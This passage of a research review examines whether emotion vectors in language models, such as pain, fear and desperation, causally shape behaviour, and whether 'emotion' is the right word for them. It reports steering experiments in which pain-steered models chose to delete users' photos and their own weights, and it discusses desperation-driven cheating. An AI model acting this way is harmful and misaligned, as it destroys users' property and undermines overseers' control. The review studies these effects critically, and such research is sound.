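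On held-out sentences, this direction separated pain from the controls with an AUROC of 0.91 to 1.00 in all 25 models. The researchers also tested sentences in which someone is injured but feels nothing. In every model, these scored below the painful sentences but above the other controls, so the direction responds somewhat to injury but mostly to pain.

More surprisingly, in all 25 models the pain direction responded more to harm aimed at the model than to the user's suffering. The researchers wrote 420 short conversations in which the user insults, threatens or gaslights the model, describes their own suffering, or has an ordinary exchange. They measured the activation just before the model's reply, in standard deviations from the average. Harm aimed at the model scored +0.43, ordinary conversation −0.35, and the user's suffering −0.60. A user's physical pain, such as a broken arm or a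 kidney stone, scored lowest of the 21 categories, at −1.43. The fear and negative-emotion directions instead responded more to the user's suffering.

Vocabulary alone doesn't explain this difference. The researchers built a pain direction from each of four sets of static word vectors. They separated painful sentences from controls fairly well, but the gap between harm to the model and the user's suffering ranged from −0.44 to +0.30, compared with +1.03 in the language models. When the researchers had the user aim the same insults at themselves, changing "You're an idiot" to "I'm an idiot", the average score for angry insults fell from +0.58 to +0.12.

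Salvaggio suggests that the direction may represent the first-person position of whoever is about to speak. The painful sentences were in the first person and ended in "I feel:", for the next words to complete. The next speaker is the target of an insult, but a user's broken arm happened to someone else. A model that portrays characters would need to represent this position to write the next speaker's response to what just happened.

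The researchers' later tests are consistent with this reading. When they swapped the roles, so that the assistant was abusive and the user was about to reply, harm to the next speaker still scored higher than the other speaker's suffering in every model. They also gave the next speaker one of nine identities, including Claude, Marie Curie, a talking dog and a talking teapot, and harm scored between +0.57 and +0.60 for all nine. When they presented each conversation as a line between two characters in the user's book, so that the model was neither the target nor the speaker, the gap shrank to about a fifth of its usual size.

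These results don't establish that the direction belongs to the next speaker, because a model given an identity in a single line may not adopt it. For example, base models sometimes just repeated "I am Maria". The researchers leave open whether the direction follows the network, the assistant, an assigned character, or the position of the next speaker.

Ferrara (2026) found in *All Quiet on the Neural Front* that the response to harm also depends on the layer. Ferrara quoted the same 20 insults and threats as addressed to the assistant, to a coworker, or to the user by their partner, and rebuilt the pain direction at every layer of three models. Insults aimed at the assistant raised the reading everywhere Ferrara first measured it, but they clearly raised it more than the other versions did in only 15 of 64 layers in Qwen2.5-32B, 6 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B, and 3 of 32 in Llama. In the late layers,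 harm aimed at other people raised it more, so the direction does not respond only to harm aimed at the model.

### What a character in pain would do

When the researchers added the pain vector to neutral prompts, such as one about putting receipts in a drawer, all 25 models wrote about being worthless, ashamed or a failure. Hardly any mentioned a body. This is weak evidence against imitation. A model imitating human writing about pain might mention bodies often, but only one of the five pain categories is physical, and the others include humiliation and repeated failure.

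The button experiments provide better evidence. The models wrote the name of one of two buttons whose supposed effects the prompt described. They never pressed anything or deleted any files. According to Salvaggio, the first version of the study argued that models would harm users to relieve simulated pain, a claim the researchers have since removed.

A comparison between working and fake relief buttons gave the claim weaker support than it first seemed to, because one model's choices were sensitive to whether steering was on, whatever the vector represented. After a model pressed the relief button, the researchers either removed the pain vector or left it in place. When the button also did some harm, the two larger models chose it again 24 to 72% of the time if it had removed the vector, and 88 to 97% of the time if it had not. This gap could suggest that the models chose the button again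 because the first press had brought no relief. But in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, which the researchers examined most closely, a random vector produced nearly the same gap as the pain vector, 52 percentage points compared with 58. A sadness vector also produced a gap.

Other results count against the idea that the model seeks relief. When the only alternative was a switch connected to nothing, the pain-steered model chose the relief button 56% of the time, compared with 86% without steering. It chose to delete the user's photos 55% of the time when the button was supposed to relieve its pain, and 75% of the time when it would get nothing in return.

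If the pain vector simply selected stories about people in pain, the model should have chosen free relief more often, because people in such stories usually try to make the pain stop. Imitation could still explain the result if the vector selects stories about despair, in which people have given up. The steered text about worthlessness fits this explanation, as does the researchers' comparison with animals that stop trying to escape pain they can't avoid. But imitation can explain almost any result if the kind of story is chosen after the result is known.

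The steered model's other choices are harder to match to a familiar character. The table shows how often the model chose the first option in each pair.

| Choice by Qwen 2.5 32B | No steering | Random vector | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos, or do nothing | 0% | 13% | 3% | 59% | 75% |
| Delete the user's photos, or turn on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 7% | 10% | 83% |
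| Delete its own weights, or turn on a lamp | 1% | 15% | 15% | 36% | 88% |
| Send a false answer, or the accurate one | 0% | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Agree with a false claim, or correct it | 0% | 11% | 15% | 13% | 3% |

A model playing a villain who deletes family photos would presumably lie as well, but this model remained honest. It also answered factual questions as accurately as before, so general damage doesn't explain the destructive choices. In another test, at most 5 of 100 random directions matched the pain vector on any of four destructive choices.

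The researchers also asked which button would be better to press and, separately, which would be worse. The unsteered model always named the harmless button as better and the harmful one as worse. The pain-steered model named the harmful button for both questions on 52% of prompts. A character, whether cruel or kind, would name a different button for each question. So the vector may draw the model toward whichever label describes destruction, without making it portray a character who wants destruction.

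That would be a causal effect beyond portrayal, but it wouldn't necessarily resemble pain. The effect may also depend on the strength of the steering. At half the strength, most choices stayed close to those of the unsteered model. At one and a half times the strength, the choices depended heavily on which button came first.

### Did fine-tuning create the character?

Before the main button experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the three models on 1,684 pairs of examples to stop them from replying that an AI feels no pain, so the models tested were not the versions that the public uses. The examples didn't mention buttons or pain, but training a model to stop denying feelings might also teach it to portray an AI that has them.

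Ferrara repeated parts of the task on Qwen models with and without this fine-tuning. When the 32-billion-parameter model could either delete the user's files or do nothing, the pain vector raised the rate of deletion from zero to 38% without fine-tuning and from zero to 36% with it. When the choice was between deleting photos and turning on a lamp, the pain-steered model chose deletion 80% of the time without fine-tuning and 83% with it. Fine-tuning doesn't explain the destructive choices, at least in this model.

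Steering can't show whether models use the pain direction in ordinary conversation. *The Pain Axis* tested this by removing the direction from 25 models and giving each one 100 hostile conversations. In 24 of the models, the replies hardly changed. The other, a small version of Gemma 2, began responding to some of the abuse as if it were a joke. To "You think nothing. You feel nothing," it replied, "That's a good one!" With two versions of the pain direction removed, it gave joking responses in 26 of the 100 conversations, compared with none before. The direction seems to help that model recognize hostility.

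The other 24 models rarely expressed distress even with the direction intact, so removing a cause of distress could reduce it only slightly. The null result in those models therefore doesn't show that they never use the direction.

### Asking about feelings after the steering stops

If a model says it feels sad while a researcher is adding a "sad" vector, the vector may simply have made the word "sad" more likely. *Kimi's Room (Preliminary Results)* (Kalfus, 2026) describes an experiment meant to avoid this problem. Kalfus first tries to convince a model that it can't feel emotions, then steers it during an unrelated task, and afterward asks whether it felt anything.

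Kalfus tested Qwen3-32B and Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kalfus gave each model a 975-word argument that language models can't feel emotion, and both produced replies agreeing with it. Every test reused these replies. Kalfus also fine-tuned Qwen on 1,200 answers it had generated after being given the argument, but left the argument out of the training text. This was meant to make Qwen answer as if already convinced. One comparison omitted the argument, and another fine-tuned Qwen in the same way with an argument that it can't count letters.

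Kalfus then asks a question such as how a doorknob latch works. While the model processes a fixed answer that it did not write, Kalfus adds an emotion vector, a control vector or nothing. The answer's wording is the same each time, so it contains no clue to which vector was present. Kalfus stops the steering before asking the question about feelings.

The design tests whether emotional reports come from imitation or from the added activation. If the model were only repeating what people say about AI, its answer should depend on the argument and not on the vector. If it named the added emotion more often after an emotion vector than after a control vector, the activation must have affected the report. This would be especially striking in a model convinced that it can't feel anything, since imitating an unfeeling machine would lead it to deny having emotions.

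However, steering can still influence the answer after it stops, because attention can copy information from the steered tokens. That information could make "sad" a likely answer to any question about emotion, even one about somebody else. The experiment is preliminary, and Kalfus doesn't present it as evidence for or against consciousness.

UK AISI tested the same route with a fixed reply, an empty pair of brackets. After the steering stopped, the models chose from ten descriptions of the vector. On average, access to the steered activations raised the probability of the correct choice by 8.2 percentage points in Qwen3-8B and 14.3 points in Qwen3-32B. Emotional wording can't explain these gains, because the reply contained no words. Accuracy varied greatly between vectors. Adding a prompt arguing that models can introspect raised the larger model's accuracy by about 5 points, so what a model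 reads about itself also affects its accuracy.

Ferrara added the pain vector to three smaller models during a neutral task, then asked in a new turn whether anything had changed. The result was almost entirely null. In 35 of the 36 combinations of model, wording and strength, the model never named pain. In the other, it named pain in 4 of 120 trials, compared with 3 of the same 120 when it was given only the altered text. Yet a probe on the activations distinguished pain from sadness at least 98% of the time. After additional training, all three models also reported the vector correctly on every test task, so the information was available for them to report.

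Ferrara also kept the vector active while the model answered. At about the strength used in the button experiments, models named pain in at most 1.9% of reports, and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen without fine-tuning always answered that nothing had changed. Under similar steering, the same model deleted the user's photos 80% of the time instead of turning on a lamp. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that steering makes the model portray a character in pain, since such a character would usually mention the pain when asked. But the model could be imitating a desperate character when it acts and an AI assistant's standard denial when it answers. Fine-tuning removes that denial, and the models still almost never named pain. Most of their answers described a change that wasn't emotional.

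At higher strengths, Ferrara found clear signs that emotional language was leaking into answers. Llama named pain in 37.8% of reports about itself and 38.3% of judgments about a neutral passage by someone else, so its apparent self-reports of pain are not evidence of anything specific to itself. For sadness and fear, models named the emotion more often in themselves than in the passage in six of 20 comparisons. In the clearest example, Qwen2.5-7B named the added fear in 37.2% of reports about itself and 7.5% of judgments about the passage.

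*LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 2026) reviews a year of work on whether models can detect added activations. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors account for much of the apparent introspection. A self-report is therefore a poor test of whether an activation affects what a model does, because a model can report an emotion due to the wording of the question, or report nothing even when the activation changes its choices.

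### What would count against pure imitation

The most direct test would change what the model can imitate. Anthropic suggests adding examples of healthy emotional regulation to the pretraining text, such as people who stay resilient under pressure. Researchers could adapt this idea by training two small models on text that differs only in whether desperate characters sometimes cheat or ask for help. If adding the "desperate" activation increased cheating only in the model trained on stories with cheating, the behavior would be copied from those stories. If it increased cheating in both models, imitation could explain the result only if the behavior came from something else in the text, such as passages in which desperate people take other kinds of risks.

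An easier test would vary the character the model plays. Suppose a model cheats on 10% of tasks whether it plays a reckless gambler or a scrupulous monk. If the "desperate" vector works only by changing how the model portrays the character, adding it might raise the gambler's rate to 40% but leave the monk's near 10%, because a scrupulous monk would usually refuse to cheat even when desperate. If both rates rose equally, that would suggest the vector affects the choice without acting through the model's representation of what the character would do.

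The model would have to stay in character for this to work. In the character tests for *The Pain Axis*, when post-trained models used their own names, they stayed in character in 92% of the replies that showed an identity, but when they played a masochist, this fell to 57%. The tests also only measured the pain direction, without adding it.

Researchers could also look for effects that human writing wouldn't lead anyone to expect, since a model can't have copied those from descriptions of people. Goldenberg and Gross argue that an emotion has to do more than influence output, and they point to changes in attention, decision speed and motivation. Some of these changes could also be imitation, because stories often describe frightened people as hasty. An effect without such a precedent would be better evidence, provided it also appeared at activation levels the model reaches without steering.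 The pain-steered model's tendency to name the same button as both better and worse has little precedent in human writing, but so far it has appeared only under strong steering.

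## Does causal influence make a representation an emotion?

Even conclusive evidence that the "desperate" vector causes the model to cheat would leave open whether "emotion" is the right word for it. A direction that makes a model write in French also influences its output, but nobody would call it an emotion. Whether the word fits depends on what else an emotion has to do, and researchers disagree about this even for people. Adolphs, Mlodinow and Barrett call emotions "essentially contested concepts" because scientists disagree about how to define them and whether conscious experience is central to them.

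### Anthropic's use of the word

Anthropic uses "functional emotions" to mean emotion-like behavior driven by internal emotion concepts, with or without feeling. The company doesn't claim that Claude has emotions as people do or that its mechanisms resemble those of the brain, and it warns against taking a model's statements about its emotions at face value. It argues that emotion words are still useful because "desperate", for example, refers to a measurable pattern that affects behavior, and developers who avoid all such language may overlook those effects.

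In The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?*, Nicole Rust compares this usage with the word "memory". A laptop has memory because it stores and retrieves information, and nobody thinks it experiences remembering. So a psychological term can have a useful meaning that leaves out experience. But the example works because people broadly agree on what memory does, and they have no such agreement about emotion.

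### Interpreting a situation

The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross accept that an emotion could exist without a body or conscious feeling, but they argue that it must interpret a situation in light of its context and reorganize how the system processes information in response.

Psychologists call the interpretation of an event appraisal. People evaluate whether an event is new, whether it affects their concerns, whether they can control it, and who caused it, so the same event can frighten one person and excite another. Goldenberg and Gross find partial support for appraisal in Claude, whose emotion readings depend on context. But it troubles them that each emotion has one consistent vector, because a meta-analysis of hundreds of brain-imaging studies found no consistent, specific pattern of active brain regions for each emotion. They conclude that the vectors are probably "abstract semantic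 representations of emotional concepts", which are closer to knowing what fear is than to being afraid.

The contrast with the brain is weaker than it looks, because an emotion vector is an average over many stories and doesn't show how their activations differ. To compare models with brains, researchers would have to measure how much the activations vary from one frightening situation to another. Keeman tried something similar with texts about grief, but the study was too small to give an answer.

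A representation of a concept could also take part in an appraisal. If the "afraid" reading rises when the model combines a drug with its dose, the model has in some sense evaluated the situation, whether or not the vector is "semantic". A stronger test would keep the event the same and change the model's goal. A failing software test is bad news if the task is to repair a program, but good news if the task is to reproduce a reported bug. If the "desperate" reading rose only in the first case, it would depend on the goal and not just on the word "failed".

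### Can attention narrow in a fixed network?

When people become afraid, their attention narrows toward the threat, they decide faster, and they become readier to act. Goldenberg and Gross regard these changes as part of the emotion itself. They see no such changes in Claude and argue that each pass through the network is "computationally fixed in its structure", with "no narrowing of attention".

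The network does run the same layers in the same order every time, but it calculates its attention weights afresh from each input. At each token, an attention head computes a vector called a query and compares it with a vector called a key at every available position. If q is the query, kⱼ is the key at position j, and d is their length in numbers, then

score(j) = q · kⱼ / √d

weight(j) = exp(score(j)) / sum of exp(score) over all positions

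Suppose three tokens concern a dangerous dose, the weather and a thank-you, with scores of 2, 1 and 1. Their attention weights are 58%, 21% and 21%. If a representation of fear changes the query so that the dose scores 3, its weight rises to 79% and the other two fall to 11% each. This narrows attention without changing the network's structure.

*Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) shows that adding a vector r to the query with strength λ changes the attention score of token j by λ(r · kⱼ)/√d. Raising every score equally does not change the attention weights, so the vector redistributes attention only if it has a larger dot product with some keys than with others.

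Attention in this technical sense only loosely resembles human attention, but researchers can measure it. In *Emotion is Not Just a Label*, Reichman, Avsian and colleagues (2026) measured it as a model answered unemotional factual questions about passages with different emotional tones. A classifier given only statistics about the attention weights identified a passage's emotion 86% of the time. Attention was spread widely for excitement and anger, and more concentrated for sadness and disgust. Fear fell in between, without the clear narrowing that Goldenberg and Gross describe in people. The passages may also have differed in sentence structure and content, which could affect attention regardless of emotion.

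In *From Encoding to Generation*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026) recorded attention while Llama 3.2 3B replied to 200 emotional messages. Words whose activations pointed toward the user's emotion received 1.89 times as much attention per token as the user's other words. They caution that this result doesn't show what influences the reply. Emotional words may also get more attention simply because they are often the most informative words in a message.

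Both studies measured responses to emotional text. To test the claim about Claude, a researcher would add the "afraid" vector to an otherwise unchanged prompt and see whether attention concentrates on the threat. *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025) reports that a vector added for another purpose shifted attention toward an image more than a change of prompt did. But Luo and colleagues found that steering often moved attention away from the few tokens a model relied on and toward less informative ones, and that this effect grew with steering strength. Scattered attention after strong steering could therefore be a sign of damage rather than emotion.

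A vector can also change behavior without relying much on changes to attention weights. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) steered three models to refuse requests or comply with them. When they froze all attention weights at their unsteered values, steering performance fell by only 8.83%. The vector worked mostly by changing the information that attention heads passed on, not by changing which tokens they drew it from. If the "afraid" vector worked the same way, Goldenberg and Gross would be right that it doesn't narrow attention, but not because the architecture is fixed.

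### Speed, caution and motivation

A model can change its decision speed by writing more or less reasoning before it acts, but not by moving through its layers faster. The "peaceful" and "relaxed" vectors shortened Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning. Vectors for unpleasant emotions lengthened it, although fear usually makes people decide faster.

More reasoning doesn't necessarily weaken an emotional influence. *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (2026) found that when Qwen3 models reasoned longer, induced emotion affected their choices more, and the reasoning contained more emotional words. This may be because an early bias accumulates as the model continues from its own text. But the finding is a correlation, and difficult choices could both lengthen the reasoning and make a model easier to sway.

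*FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) provides the closest match to a known effect of human fear, in a model that judges earthquake damage from photographs. Without intervention, the model labeled 10 of the 37 unsafe buildings unsafe, and none of the other 28. Zhou extracted a fear direction from emotional scenes that showed no structural damage. Adding it led the model to identify 28 of the 37 unsafe buildings. Subtracting it stopped the model from labeling any building unsafe, while a happiness direction and a random direction of the same size had no significant effect.

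Zhou separated the model's ability to tell buildings apart from its readiness to call one unsafe. If H is the share of unsafe buildings it catches, F is the share of other buildings it wrongly labels unsafe, and z converts a proportion into its position on a normal curve, then

sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A lower criterion means that the model needs less evidence before it calls a building unsafe. Steering made the model more cautious, lowering the criterion from 1.35 to −0.16. But it also lowered sensitivity, the model's ability to tell unsafe buildings from the rest, from 1.52 to 1.03. These figures imply that the steered model wrongly labeled about 10 of the 28 other buildings unsafe.

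This goes beyond emotional wording, because a direction from unrelated scenes changed a practical judgment. Fear still may not be the cause, since a direction for danger could have the same effect and Zhou's controls did not include one. Steering only the stage that interprets the photographs produced 94.4% of the effect, so the model may have described the buildings as more damaged rather than required less evidence when it made its decision.

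Evidence of a change in motivation is weaker. In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had models play the Iowa Gambling Task, where players choose repeatedly from four decks of cards and have to learn that the two decks with larger immediate gains lose money in the long run. They first had each model imagine a scene meant to evoke an emotion without naming it. Emotion had no significant effect on the models' decisions on average, but in some settings anger made them less sensitive to penalties and led them to settle on a few decks too early.

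The researchers induced emotion through text and checked it by asking the models to rate it, so these results don't show what an emotion vector would do. The effect of the imagined scene might also have faded over the game's 100 rounds.

### How long the activation lasts

Goldenberg and Gross describe emotions as lasting longer than reflexes but shorter than moods. An emotion persists through an episode and fades as the situation resolves. This persistence is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's finding that the vectors mainly follow the current or upcoming text.

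Without steering, the model's weights and the transcript determine all its activations. The software usually stores activations from earlier tokens to save time, but it could discard them and recompute them from the text. An ordinary language model therefore has no mood beyond what the transcript produces, whereas a person can stay irritable after forgetting the quarrel that upset them.

We can reasonably call an emotion-like activation a state in the engineer's sense, meaning the condition of a system at a given moment. But the word "state" is misleading if it suggests something that builds up by itself or carries over into an unrelated conversation.

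Emotional information can nevertheless remain detectable for hundreds of tokens. In *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, Zhang and Zhong (2025) trained a probe to identify the emotion of a user's message from activations during the reply. Anger and fear lasted longest, while joy and surprise faded quickly. The probe may have been relying on the reply itself, since several paragraphs of soothing advice suggest that the user was upset. A classifier given only the words of the reply would show how much of the signal came from them.

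Bollepally and colleagues seem to have found the opposite for anger, but the two studies measured different things. Theirs measured how closely activations aligned with the direction for the user's emotion, and the average cosine similarity fell from 0.239 for the user's message to 0.125 for the reply. The drop was largest for "furious" and "angry", while replies to grateful messages aligned with gratitude even more than the messages did. A calm reply to an angry user can contain plenty of evidence that the user was angry without resembling angry text. The information that persists is about the user and doesn't amount to a mood of the model.

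Developers who want a model to have a lasting mood have had to add one. *Sentipolis* (2026) calls the lack of emotional carryover in simulated characters "emotional amnesia" and gives them an emotional state that lasts between encounters. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) compared agents that stored an emotional state with agents that recomputed it at every turn. The agents that recomputed it showed no recovery after hostile exchanges. They also showed no hysteresis, which is when the current state depends on the path that led to it. A simple rule for updating the stored state was enough to produce recovery.

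Such a rule might keep 80% of the old value and add 20% of the current reading. If an insult gives a reading of 1 and later turns give 0, the stored value is 0.20 after the insult, then 0.16, then 0.13. The stored value persists in a way that the vectors don't, but the program around the language model maintains it.

### Standards borrowed from research on belief

In *Functional Emotion Without Character*, Zare (2026) asks what a representation must do to count as emotional. Zare starts with four standards for beliefs, which Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) proposed in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

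| Standard | What it requires of a belief | Zare's assessment of emotion vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Use | It helps determine what the model writes | Best supported, because steering changes behavior |
| Coherence | It stays the same when a sentence is rephrased and fits with related beliefs | Partly supported, because similar emotions have similar vectors, but systematic tests of rephrasing are missing |
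| Uniformity | The same method of reading it works across subjects | Not established, although the vectors work for different speakers and stories |
| Accuracy | It is usually correct where the model should know the answer | No direct equivalent |

Herrmann and Levinstein warn against relying on a single standard. In their earlier work, the accuracy of probes that had seemed to detect true sentences fell from over 80% to 40–60% when the test included negated sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly". The probes were detecting something that happened to coincide with truth in the original data.

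Zare considers the support limited even for use. Steering shows that a vector affects output, but not that it coordinates appraisal, attention, memory and readiness to act, as an emotion would. This objection is close to Goldenberg and Gross's, but it does not rely on their assumption that a fixed network cannot support such coordination.

The evidence is mixed on whether a single direction works uniformly across different inputs. Zhou's fear direction came from natural scenes but also worked on damaged buildings, which suggests that some directions carry over to other subject matter. Xing and colleagues found that vectors from images raised the matching emotion in a model's answers and, on average, lowered the others. However, their story-based and image-based vectors were only weakly similar, which suggests that a single vector may not detect an emotion equally well in stories and images.

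Zare replaces accuracy with appropriateness, meaning whether an emotion fits the situation, which requires a judgment about how one ought to respond. This standard applies only if the emotion is the model's own. If the "afraid" vector represents that a character is afraid, it can be judged for accuracy. The same vector seems to represent both the model's own emotions and those of characters, so researchers would need to establish whose emotion it represents before choosing a standard.

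### A history of its own

Zare grants that steering can't show whether a model has emotions of its own or only concepts inherited from human text. As evidence of the model's own emotions, Zare asks for activations that track its operating history and circumstances in ways that human emotion concepts in its training data don't fully explain.

Giving the model a record of past conversations would not be enough. Zare distinguishes a stored log from autobiographical memory, in which past events change how the system evaluates new ones and what it expects. Full gratitude includes remembering a benefit and feeling a continuing obligation. A model can write a warm thank-you because the current text describes a kindness, without retaining anything afterward.

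An experimenter could show a model the same failed programming attempts, described as its own in one version and as a colleague's in the other. A higher "desperate" reading for its own failures would show that the model represents whose failures they are. But a forged transcript with the same text would produce the same activations, so the result wouldn't show that the reading tracks what really happened. Meeting Zare's demand probably requires a system whose experience leaves some trace besides the words in its input.

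Zare also asks that something be at stake for the system. A robot's draining battery limits what it can do whether or not any text mentions it, while a model can ignore a sentence about a battery. Claude's token budget, the amount of text it may still process, is a borderline case. Anthropic found that the "desperate" vector activated when Claude noticed during a long programming session that it was using up this budget. The limit is real, but Claude may be responding only to text about it. To test this, researchers could vary the actual and stated budgets separately. If the vector's activation followed a false statement about the budget, it would be tracking the description rather than the budget itself.

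A lack of personal history does not rule out every emotion. In Zare's own framework, a robot that regulates its battery could have momentary emotions without any personal history. History matters more for emotions such as shame and resentment, and for lasting character.

### Do human emotion words fit?

*The Anthropic Problem*, a newsletter essay, argues that the researchers imposed 171 human categories on Claude and translated its internal states into the nearest human equivalents. It proposes starting with the model's behavior instead and letting categories emerge from the data.

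The criticism is partly right, because averaging activations produces a vector for any word researchers choose. Finding 171 vectors is therefore no evidence that Claude has 171 emotions. Methods that start without emotion labels don't avoid the problem entirely, because researchers still have to name the results.

We can judge an emotion word by whether it correctly predicts behavior that researchers haven't yet observed. "Fear" did well in Zhou's experiment, where the model became more cautious about damaged buildings. "Pain" did poorly in the button experiments, where the steered model chose free relief less often than the unsteered one. Few people would have predicted from the word "relaxed" that the model would delete files.

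The Transmitter suggests that a word other than "emotion" would prevent confusion, but concedes good alternatives are hard to find. Zare's "emotion-concept representation" is clumsy, but it fits what the experiments measured and doesn't imply that a "desperate" model wants relief or will still be desperate in its next conversation.
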